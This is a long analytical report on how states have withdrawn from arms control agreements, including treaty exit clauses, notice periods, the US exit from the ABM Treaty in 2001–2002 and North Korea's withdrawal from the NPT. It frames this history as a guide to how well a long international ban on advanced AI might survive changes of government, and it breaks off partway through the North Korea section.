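# Arms control treaty withdrawals after changes of government, and what they imply for a long ban on advanced AI

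## How states leave arms control agreements

Arms control agreements commit states, usually rivals, to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, or to let one another check what they have. The best known date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile defenses and later scrapped a whole class of missiles, and nearly every state eventually joined a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of these agreements have no end date, but the best known let a party withdraw after a few months' notice, and some of the most important ended when a party did so.

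Five notable withdrawals came after a new government took power. Under George W. Bush, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles, in 2002. Under Donald Trump, it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, in 2020. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), more than eight years after its own last succession but only two years after Bush took office in Washington. Both the Bush and Trump administrations doubted that formal arms control did much for American security, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalog of agreements, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). If a change of government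 is enough to end a limit on weapons, a limit meant to last for decades, such as the international bans on advanced AI that some researchers propose, has to survive many such changes.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

How hard it is to leave an agreement depends first on its legal form. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for Congress, describes three forms used in US practice. A treaty, in the American sense, is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate has approved it, though in international law the word covers any binding agreement between states. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president makes it without that vote. A political commitment, which Mulligan calls a non-binding instrument, creates no legal duty, though a government may still have strong moral and political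 reasons to keep it.

A new president can leave a political commitment at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, doing so does not violate international law, whether or not the text contains a withdrawal clause (an article that lets a party leave and sets out how). The other side can still retaliate. The Obama administration treated the Iran deal as a political commitment, although some observers thought a UN Security Council resolution had later made parts of it legally binding.

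How a president can leave an executive agreement depends partly on how it was made. If a president made it under the office's own constitutional powers, a successor can end it alone. If Congress authorized it by statute, the statute may specify how it ends. Congress has also sometimes required that an agreement be ended. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which instructed the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. Lawyers still disagree about whether a president can unilaterally leave an agreement that Congress approved after a president made it, especially a trade agreement.

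A treaty is the hardest of the three forms to enter, but three of the four US exits above were from treaties that the Senate had approved. The treaty form did not prevent these withdrawals, though it gave the other parties six months' warning.

### The supreme interests clause

Most of the major nuclear treaties use the same withdrawal clause, known as the supreme interests clause. It goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Under that treaty, a party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, and must give the other parties three months' notice (text reproduced in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1963).

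The key words are "if it decides." They let the state that wants to leave judge, without the agreement of any court or committee, whether extraordinary events have happened and whether they endanger its supreme interests.

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty deliberately kept its withdrawal clause vague. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes the short list of grounds they discussed: a party breaking the treaty, a dangerous nuclear test by a state outside it, or a test that nobody could attribute. The Soviet Union did not want the text to point openly at China, and the looser wording let both superpowers cover such cases without naming them. When the NPT followed a few years later, the United States insisted on a similar clause, arguing that the Senate would not approve the treaty otherwise. Soviet diplomats thought the clause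 unnecessary because, in their view, a sovereign state could always leave.

Other governments proposed different conditions for withdrawal, but neither Egypt's nor Brazil's wording was adopted. Egypt argued that states should not have absolute discretion to leave, and that withdrawal should depend on someone having violated the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons to another state. Brazil wanted a state to be free to leave over circumstances that merely "may affect" its supreme interests. The NPT did add two procedural requirements to the 1963 text. The withdrawing state must also notify the UN Security Council, and it must include a statement of the events it is citing.

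Experts disagree about how much the statement constrains a state that wants to leave. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), an American and a Soviet veteran of the NPT talks, hold that the right to withdraw is qualified, because a party must first decide that such events exist. Nielsen and Simpson conclude only that a state must have some grounds and explain them, and that the Security Council can judge those grounds but nobody can veto the withdrawal. The wording supports this weaker conclusion better. They also observe that the negotiators thought almost entirely about withdrawals provoked by someone else's cheating or by a state outside the treaty, and gave little thought to a party leaving without such provocation. A withdrawal by a new government that simply takes a different view of the treaty is one such case.

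### Notice periods

The notice period is the time between the announcement of a withdrawal and its taking legal effect. Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties* that during those months the withdrawing state remains bound by all its treaty obligations, and that it can still be held responsible afterward for any breach it commits in that time. This rule discourages states from withdrawing and immediately doing what the treaty forbids. The notice period also gives a government time to change its mind, since it can revoke its notice at any point before the withdrawal takes effect.

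| Agreement | Legal form | Reason required | Notice period | Who must receive notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Treaty | Statement of extraordinary events | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Treaty | Statement of extraordinary events | Six months | The other party |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Treaty | Statement of extraordinary events | Six months | The other party |
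| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Treaty | None | Six months | Canada or Hungary, as depositary, and all other parties |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | None in law | None in law | No legal requirement |

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons kept the three months' notice required by the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The ABM Treaty (1972) doubled the period to six months, and the INF Treaty repeated the ABM wording almost exactly. Under Open Skies, by contrast, a member can leave without giving any reason, but its notice triggers a conference of all the members, 30 to 60 days later, to consider how the departure will affect the treaty.

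Three months is short compared with other treaties too. Helfer gives six or twelve months as the usual notice period, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts even a four-month period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. A state leaving the NPT to build a bomb therefore has to give less notice than the United States or the Soviet Union had to give to leave the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses.

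Six months is also short compared with a term of office. A US president who gives notice in the first weeks can complete the withdrawal with more than three years of the term left. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which the Obama administration treated as an executive agreement, required a longer delay. Trump announced in June 2017 that he intended to leave, but under the agreement's terms the United States could not complete its exit before November 2020, the month of the next presidential election. A delay of that length gives voters a say before the exit has had much time to matter. None of the five agreements in the table requires a delay nearly that long.

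### What the Vienna Convention adds

A state can leave a treaty by following its withdrawal clause, if it has one. Other situations fall under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch treat much of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. However, Mulligan cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagreed on important points.

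Under Article 56, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must also give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer cites a 2010 sample of 142 agreements in which more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause.

The article was a compromise. In his 1963 draft rules on the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, Humphrey Waldock had listed types of treaty, including disarmament treaties, that should run indefinitely if their texts did not mention exit. The commission dropped the list, so it remains unsettled whether a state can leave a disarmament treaty that has no exit clause, but a state that tried would start with a weak legal case.

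In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that the covenant did not permit withdrawal. The committee reasoned that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country and that a change of government cannot take them away. In 2000 North Korea sent the committee its long overdue report, apparently accepting that it was still a party.

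Article 60 covers material breach, which is either repudiating the treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the remaining parties can end it only if they all agree, but a state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which could easily happen in arms control.

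Changed circumstances are a much narrower ground for withdrawal. Under Article 62, a state can rely on them only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. An election result would fail this test because the parties foresee elections and a new president does not alter what a missile treaty requires. A state that invokes either article must also notify the other parties and, except in urgent cases, give them at least three months to object.

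Helfer notes that the drafters meant these grounds, together with whatever the treaty itself provides, to be the only lawful ways to leave. A change of government is not one of them. The party to a treaty is the state, so a new government inherits its predecessor's obligations and can leave only in the ways its predecessor could.

### Who decides in the United States

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to enter a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. Since about 1900, the executive branch has consistently maintained that the president may withdraw without congressional approval. Its lawyers cite the president's role as the country's sole representative in foreign affairs, and some compare ending a treaty to dismissing an official, which a president can often do alone even though the Senate confirmed the appointment. Opponents compare it to repealing a law, which requires Congress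 to pass a new one, and argue that ending a treaty should therefore require at least the Senate's consent.

The Supreme Court came closest to an answer in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had given notice to end the US defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court threw the case out without hearing argument. Four justices considered it a political question for the president and Congress to settle. A fifth, Lewis Powell, disagreed but thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president. No majority ruled on whether Carter had acted lawfully, and the treaty ended on schedule.

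In practice, leaving the question to politics has meant leaving it to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* says the president can decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized the country's supreme interests, and can give notice, without consulting Congress or obtaining its approval. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Harold Koh, argues that Congress should have to take part in leaving agreements it helped to make, even the Iran deal. But Koh also lists ten arrangements that the Trump administration had announced it was leaving since 2017, from the INF Treaty to the Universal Postal Union treaty, which suggests that practice was far from the rule he wanted. The United States is not unusual in this. *Treaty Exit and Intra-Branch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic Law*,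 which draws on cases from several countries, says the executive usually carries out withdrawal by itself.

A US president needs the votes of 67 of 100 senators to join a treaty but can leave it without Senate approval. A later president who wanted to rejoin would ordinarily need 67 votes again.

### New leaders, new parties, new regimes

In a change of government, a new leader or party takes control of a state's executive, by election or succession. A new leader can have different effects from a new party. A new leader may come from the same party or even the same family, as Kim Jong Il did when he succeeded his father in North Korea in 1994, and may keep the same advisers and supporters. A new party usually brings in different officials, some of whom may have spent years opposing the agreement they now have to carry out.

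A change of regime replaces the political system itself, as happened when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Even that did not end its arms control obligations. The United States regarded twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the INF Treaty, and four of them actively helped implement it, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In December 2001, Bush sent notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to Russia and three other former republics, according to the same archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

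The law governs how a government may leave a treaty but has little bearing on its reasons for leaving. Mohammed Shaker, whose history of the NPT Nielsen and Simpson draw on, found it hard to imagine a state leaving purely over the treaty's subject matter. He expected withdrawal to require a far-reaching realignment of the country's foreign policy, and a change of government can bring roughly that. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty less than eleven months after he took office. But Trump took just over two years to give notice on the INF Treaty, and the Congressional Research Service records that the Obama administration had already accused Russia of violating it.

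When a state leaves a treaty after a change of government, the new government may have caused the exit, or changed circumstances may have led to it anyway. Official withdrawal notices are poor evidence of motive, because a supreme interests clause requires a government to cite extraordinary events whatever its real reasons. Better evidence is how the previous government responded to the same facts, and whether states also leave without a change of government.

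## The United States leaves the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of violating it. He argued that the rivalry behind the treaty had ended and that the treaty now kept the country from defending itself against smaller enemies. Republicans in Congress had pressed for a national missile defense since the mid-1990s, and in 1999 large majorities of both parties voted for one, although the treaty banned it. A Democratic president would have faced the same pressure. How much the change of government mattered therefore depends on how the Clinton administration had handled that pressure and what Al Gore, its vice president and Bush's opponent in 2000, was likely to do.

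### What the treaty limited

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defenses against long-range ballistic missiles, which carry nuclear warheads. As signed in 1972, it let each side defend two places, its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not together defend a whole region.

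Other rules made it harder to prepare a national defense in advance. Neither side could develop, test or deploy defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, or give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to hit long-range missiles. New early warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. Large radars take years to build, so these rules lengthened each side's breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after it stopped observing a limit, to obtain what the limit was meant to prevent.

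A protocol signed in 1974 cut the allowance to one defense site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but dismantled the system within a few months of deploying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002). The United States therefore went without the one site it was allowed for most of the treaty's life.

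The negotiators limited defenses to restrain offensive missiles. Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack. If one built a national missile defense, the other would worry that its surviving missiles could no longer get through, and would build more to overwhelm the interceptors. In *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, written for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors such treaties, Boese (2002) describes the expected result as a never-ending race between offense and defense.

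A defense could also make a crisis more dangerous. One hundred interceptors would make little difference against 1,000 warheads, but they could matter a lot if a first strike had already reduced the enemy's force to 150. The side with the defense might see an advantage in striking first, and the other side might fire early because it feared such a strike.

Even officials who wanted a missile defense accepted part of this reasoning. Disarmament Diplomacy's *NMD Debate in Run-Up to US Elections* (2000) quotes William Cohen, Clinton's defense secretary, telling business leaders that an enemy could easily overwhelm a defense by adding missiles. He concluded that the United States should build a defense only alongside agreements that kept reducing the number of missiles.

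That reasoning made sense for two countries with thousands of warheads each. A few dozen interceptors meant to stop a handful of North Korean missiles would do little to weaken Russia's deterrent. But the treaty banned national missile defenses of any size. By the late 1990s, the main dispute in Washington was whether to amend the treaty or leave it.

### Pressure on the treaty before 2001

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for partly space-based missile defenses. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defenses. In October 1985 his administration announced a "broad interpretation" that got around the ban by applying it only to the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. Administration lawyers based this reading on the treaty's definition of a missile defense as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers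 and radars, and on an agreed statement that the two sides would discuss limits on any future systems using other physical principles, such as lasers. Under the traditional, narrow interpretation, the ban also covered new technology in space.

Senate Democrats led by Sam Nunn objected that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty. Congress used its control of the budget to keep tests within that reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. A government that disliked the treaty could try to loosen it by reinterpreting it, without giving notice, and a later government could reverse this just as easily.

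In September 1994 Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, jointly affirmed that preserving the treaty was important. Two months later Republicans won control of both houses of Congress after campaigning partly on missile defense. They distrusted the administration's view of the threat. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy*, a conservative critique, faults Clinton for accepting a 1995 intelligence estimate that put the missile threat 10 to 15 years away. Forty-one members of the House sued the administration in 1996, claiming that it was ignoring a missile defense law and refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated, according to the court opinion in Counsel Stack's *Memorandum Opinion*.

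Two events in the summer of 1998 strengthened the Republican case. In July, a commission that Congress had set up under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could, within about five years of deciding to do so, build a missile able to reach the United States, and that the United States might have little warning that one was being built. At the end of August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket could not have reached the United States, but it was more advanced than most analysts had expected.

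The National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which the Senate passed by 97 votes to 3, made it US policy to deploy an effective national defense "as soon as is technologically possible." The vote does not show that all 97 senators supported leaving the treaty. A senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2000) recalled that deployment still depended on Congress providing the funds, and the act also committed the country to seeking further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces.

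Clinton signed the act in July 1999 and announced the next day that he had not yet decided to deploy anything. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Says No to NMD As Program Lags* lists the four criteria he would use to decide: the readiness of the technology, the threat, the cost, and the effect on overall US security, including arms control. Meanwhile, his diplomats asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited defense, and Russia refused.

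On September 1, 2000, President Clinton left the decision on deploying a national missile defense to his successor. One intercept test had succeeded and two had failed, and the finished interceptor's booster rocket had not yet flown. In *Remarks at Georgetown University*, Clinton (2000) also noted that the system needed radars on allied territory and that the allies wanted the treaty preserved. But he insisted that no other country could have a veto over American security, and he accepted that his successor might go ahead without Russia's agreement.

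### From the campaign pledge to the notice

Bush had already taken a harder line. On May 23, 2000, standing beside Rumsfeld, Colin Powell and other senior Republicans, he asked Clinton not to constrain the next president. Bush (2000) argued in *Statement by George W. Bush* that having no treaty would be better than having a flawed one. That September, in written answers for Arms Control Today's *Presidential Election Forum* (2000), he said he would offer Russia amendments to the ABM Treaty and, if Russia rejected them, "give prompt notice" that the United States was leaving it.

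In October, Russia's foreign ministry stated that adapting the treaty to a US national defense was "altogether impossible," because the whole point of the treaty was to ban such defenses. If the ministry meant this, Bush's condition for withdrawal was nearly met before Americans voted.

Bush moved more cautiously at first once in office. In a speech on May 1, 2001, he called for the United States and Russia to move beyond the treaty, but he neither described a replacement nor repeated his campaign threat to withdraw, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*. Powell, now secretary of state, thought the replacement might be a framework or another treaty. Democrats were about to regain the Senate after one Republican left his party, and they prepared to resist his plans. Joe Biden warned that China might increase its roughly 20 ICBMs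 to "closer to 800" if the United States left the treaty and deployed missile defenses, the Arms Control Association reported.

Bush and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, met five times between June and November 2001. Their governments described the talks differently afterward. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Putin maintained that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Rumsfeld, again defense secretary and the treaty's most outspoken opponent in the cabinet, replied that Washington had made a number of proposals, but he acknowledged spending "the better part of the year" looking for a way for both countries to withdraw. This supports Putin's main point. Bush had promised to seek amendments first and withdraw only if they failed, but his administration spent much of its effort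 trying to get Russia to withdraw too.

On November 29 the UN General Assembly voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, in favor of preserving the treaty. On December 13 Bush announced the withdrawal, and the State Department sent the formal notices.

The State Department's statement of extraordinary events, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited states and other groups that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states that were developing long-range missiles. It also said that some of these actors were willing to use such weapons against the United States, and that this had "recently been demonstrated," an allusion to the September 11 attacks.

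Those attacks do not explain the withdrawal well. Bush had made his pledge a year earlier, and no missile defense would have stopped the hijacked airliners. Biden doubted that the threats jeopardized the country's supreme interests, as the treaty required for withdrawal. He also doubted that winning the argument would have "any practical political consequence," and he was right, because the treaty let the withdrawing state decide whether it had met that standard.

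Putin called the decision mistaken but told Russians that it did not threaten them, since their missiles could already overcome missile defenses. His restraint made it easier for the United States to leave. He wanted closer relations with Washington, and after a decade of economic decline Russia could do little to retaliate.

### The exit and the lawsuit

Opponents in Congress acted late. On June 6, 2002, a week before the withdrawal took effect, Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not take it up at that point. Kucinich appealed, and the House voted 254 to 169 to set the appeal aside. Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate in the Senate, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*.

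On June 11, Kucinich and his allies sued. The plaintiffs, eventually 32 House members, compared ending a treaty to repealing a law, since the Constitution makes both treaties and federal laws the supreme law of the land. The treaty lapsed on June 13 with little ceremony or protest.

Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on December 30 without deciding whether Bush had acted lawfully. He held that the members lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Under a 1997 Supreme Court decision, *Raines v. Byrd*, individual legislators generally cannot sue over a loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole, and these members had already tried to persuade the House and lost the vote. Bates also followed the four justices in *Goldwater v. Carter* who had regarded treaty termination as a political question. The plaintiffs decided in January not to appeal.

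Bates stressed that Congress itself had not claimed a role in the withdrawal or authorized anyone to sue on its behalf. A suit backed by a majority of either house might therefore have a better chance. Neither house had such a majority in 2002, although Democrats controlled the Senate throughout the notice period.

### What followed

Russia announced on June 14 that it would no longer observe START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles make a crisis less stable because an attacker can destroy several warheads with one or two of its own, so the owner has a reason to fire early. Boese considered the announcement largely symbolic, since START II had never entered into force. The treaty was already in trouble under Clinton, because Russia's parliament had ratified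 it in 2000 on the understanding that the United States would keep the ABM Treaty, and the Senate had never approved a related 1997 agreement on which shorter-range defenses the ABM Treaty allowed.

The loss of START II mattered more later. Oliker (2017), in *U.S.-Russian Arms Control*, counts 96 Russian Yars missiles in service at the end of 2016, each declared as carrying four warheads. START II would have banned this kind of missile. The 384 declared warheads were about a quarter of the 1,550 that a later treaty, New START, allowed Russia. Russia has consistently justified its multiple warheads as a response to US missile defenses, which is the reaction the ABM Treaty's negotiators had feared.

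Warhead numbers still fell. On May 24, 2002, three weeks before the exit, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which required each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. START I, the treaty then in force, allowed 6,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush had planned to make the American cuts without a treaty and agreed to one only because Russia insisted. The Moscow Treaty contained no means of verification.

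The United States was slow to deploy the missile defense. In December 2002 Bush ordered ten ground-based interceptors to be deployed in 2004, six at Fort Greely in Alaska and four in California, with ten more in Alaska in 2005. A year after the exit, Boese judged in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* that this plan was essentially the same as Clinton's. The treaty might have allowed the first ten interceptors, because the Pentagon had originally described the Alaska installation as a test site.

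Five of the first eight intercept tests had succeeded by then, but under easy conditions. The target carried a transponder whose data helped plan the interception, the decoys did not look much like the warhead, and a substitute booster carried the interceptor. Ronald Kadish, the general in charge of the program, called the tests "very scripted" and said Bush had "taken our excuses away" by leaving the treaty.

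The first interceptors went into their silos in 2004, and by the end of 2017 the United States had 44. Through 2023 the system had hit its target in a little over half of about 20 attempts, all of them planned tests. That is a poor record for a defense against nuclear weapons, although commanders could fire several interceptors at each incoming missile.

In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including the heavy Sarmat ICBM, a maneuvering hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and told Russian legislators that they were a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and the withdrawal was probably only part of the reason for the weapons. Russia needed to replace its aging heavy missiles anyway, and Oliker notes that its weapons designers and factories had become a lobby for building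 more. But several of the new weapons make military sense mainly as ways to evade missile defenses.

American plans have since grown well beyond a few dozen interceptors. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited even testing space interceptors. No treaty now limits American missile defenses, so he did not have to withdraw from one or give Russia notice.

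### The arguments over the exit

Soon after the exit, its defenders could argue that the missile threat from smaller states was real, that no arms race had started, and that both large arsenals were shrinking. The first point has held up best, although the threat grew slowly. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, about 14 years after the earliest date implied by the Rumsfeld Commission's warning. The second point was fair in 2003, when Boese found that no country was known to have expanded its forces in response, but it is weaker evidence about the long run because new missiles take a decade or more to develop. Warhead numbers fell for other reasons, since both governments already had more weapons than they wanted to pay for.

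Critics argued that withdrawal was unnecessary. Senator Jack Reed said the technologies that would have broken the treaty were "mere concepts" years from use, and Biden and Senator Carl Levin said the Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked a long-range missile attack as the least likely threat to the country. The Congressional Research Service did find real constraints in the treaty, especially its rules against testing mobile defenses or using shorter-range systems against long-range missiles. But the Pentagon made little use of its new freedom in the first year. It held two intercept tests against long-range targets and had a ship's radar observe both, but did not use the radar's data to guide the interceptor.

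Some of the critics' predictions failed as well. Russia had warned that more than 30 other security agreements could collapse, but they did not. China's ICBM force grew to about 400 by American estimates in the mid-2020s, but most of that growth came nearly two decades after the exit, and US missile defense was one of several likely reasons for it. On balance, the critics had the better case about timing. In 2002 the United States gave up a limit on Russian incentives for very little it could use before 2004, and it could have negotiated for longer with almost no harm to its defenses.

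### What Gore would probably have done

Gore's position on what he might eventually do about the treaty was not very far from Bush's. In the same forum in which Bush pledged to give notice, Gore wrote that he would work hard to persuade Russia to modify the treaty but would not let Russian opposition block a system that was ready, affordable and needed. At one point in the campaign, he told reporters he would consider scrapping the treaty if a defense required it, according to KCRW's *Star Wars continued?*.

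The two men differed more over what had to happen before deployment. Gore supported Clinton's deferral, and his foreign policy adviser listed the same four criteria for deployment that Clinton had used. By that standard the technology was not ready in 2001. The permanent booster had still not flown by the middle of 2003, and Clinton had expected a working system no earlier than 2006 or 2007. The law did not force an early choice either. Clinton's aides disagreed about when building a new radar in Alaska would breach the treaty. Cohen understood that the breach would happen only when workers laid the rails on which the radar turned. The original schedule put that work in 2002, and the deferral pushed it back further. Gore's party would also have held him back. In July 2000 Biden and 30 other Democratic senators had urged Clinton to take no steps toward deployment.

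A Gore administration would therefore probably have kept the treaty through 2002 while it tested the system and sought amendments, and it might have obtained some. Russia ruled out amendments in October 2000, but by December 2001 Putin claimed he had been willing to modify the treaty. He risked nothing by saying so once Bush had decided to leave, so his claim is only modest evidence that a deal was available. Clinton's limited system was also easier for Moscow to accept than the sea- and space-based defenses that Bush wanted to explore.

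Whether the treaty would have lasted the decade is much less certain. The 1999 act would have remained law, North Korea would have kept building missiles, and September 11 would have made it harder for any president to justify going without a missile defense. Gore had also reserved the right to withdraw if the tests went well and Russia still refused to amend the treaty. The change of government probably explains why the United States left in 2001–2002, and why it left before a serious attempt at amendment. But the pressure to leave had been building in Congress since at least 1994.

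## North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993–2003

North Korea left the NPT under the same ruling family that had joined it, whereas the United States left the ABM Treaty after a change of government. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it three months later. His son Kim Jong Il succeeded him in 1994 and completed the withdrawal in January 2003. The same party stayed in power in North Korea throughout, while opposition parties took power in the United States in 1993 and 2001 and in South Korea in 1998.

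### The treaty's bargain and North Korea's accession

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets different rules for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and for everyone else. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament and not to help other states get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to trade in the technology.

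The weak point of this bargain is that the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical process called reprocessing can extract for use in bombs. A member may build the reactor and even the reprocessing plant, as long as inspectors can check them. If it then withdraws, it keeps what it has built, and its breakout time may be short.

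North Korea joined the treaty on December 12, 1985, after the Soviet Union, its main supplier of nuclear technology, pressed it to join and offered it nuclear power stations. KCNA (2003), the North Korean state news agency, later gave two motives: removing the American nuclear threat and solving the country's energy problem. The treaty required North Korea to start negotiating a safeguards agreement no later than the day it joined, and to have the agreement in force within 18 months of starting. The agreement took effect only in April 1992, almost five years late. By then North Korea had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, since 1986, and had nearly finished a large reprocessing plant beside it.

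### The missing plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel at the plant only once, in 1990, and had extracted a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

In an IAEA (1993) briefing to the Security Council, Hans Blix, the head of the agency, compared the plutonium and waste samples to "two gloves which don't match". The mix of isotopes in the waste indicated that North Korea had produced plutonium it had not declared, and the declared plutonium implied waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analysis pointed to several rounds of reprocessing instead of one, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to kilograms, a few of which are enough for a bomb.

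A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so the agency looked for the waste. Its officials visited one suspected building in September 1992 and saw a single story containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower story, which landscaping had since hidden. At another site nearby, North Korea had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

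North Korea insisted that the sites were military and objected that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, a procedure for visiting places that routine inspections do not cover. The agency had never used this procedure for an undeclared site. The agency's board of 35 member states backed him on February 25 and asked him to report again within a month.

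### The notice of March 1993

North Korea gave notice on March 12. Its statement, reproduced in *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), cited a threat to its supreme interests from Team Spirit, a large military exercise that the United States and South Korea had skipped in 1992 and just resumed. It also cited the demand for a special inspection, which North Korea described as an American attempt to open its military sites one after another.

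The inspection was probably the more important reason. North Korea had long objected to Team Spirit, but it had joined the treaty while the exercise was held every year. The board's demand was new, and an inspection could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Bill Clinton's inauguration seven weeks earlier does not explain the notice. Inspectors had found the discrepancies in July 1992, and the previous administration had announced the plan to resume Team Spirit that October. There was also more continuity in Pyongyang than the later succession suggests. Kim Jong Il already commanded the armed forces and had put the country on a "semi-war" footing four days before the notice.

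Blix replied on the day of the notice that North Korea had to keep accepting inspections until its withdrawal took effect, which was the ordinary rule for notice periods. North Korea refused to let the inspection team in, and on April 1 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. On May 11 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations history.

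The three-month notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate. American and North Korean officials met in New York from June 2 and reached an agreement on June 11, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The two governments' *Joint Statement* (1993) contained assurances against the threat or use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary." *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in Arms Control Today, welcomed the delay because it allowed more time, but did not consider the problem solved.

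North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice rather than canceling it, although the NPT has no provision for suspending a notice. It then used the suspended notice to argue that normal inspections no longer applied. A foreign ministry memorandum, which Pak (1994) sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, claimed a "unique status" for the country and described its safeguards agreement as effectively suspended since June 12, 1993. North Korea let inspectors service their cameras and seals but not investigate the missing plutonium. Blix had already reported in December 1993 that such limited access could no longer give any meaningful assurance.

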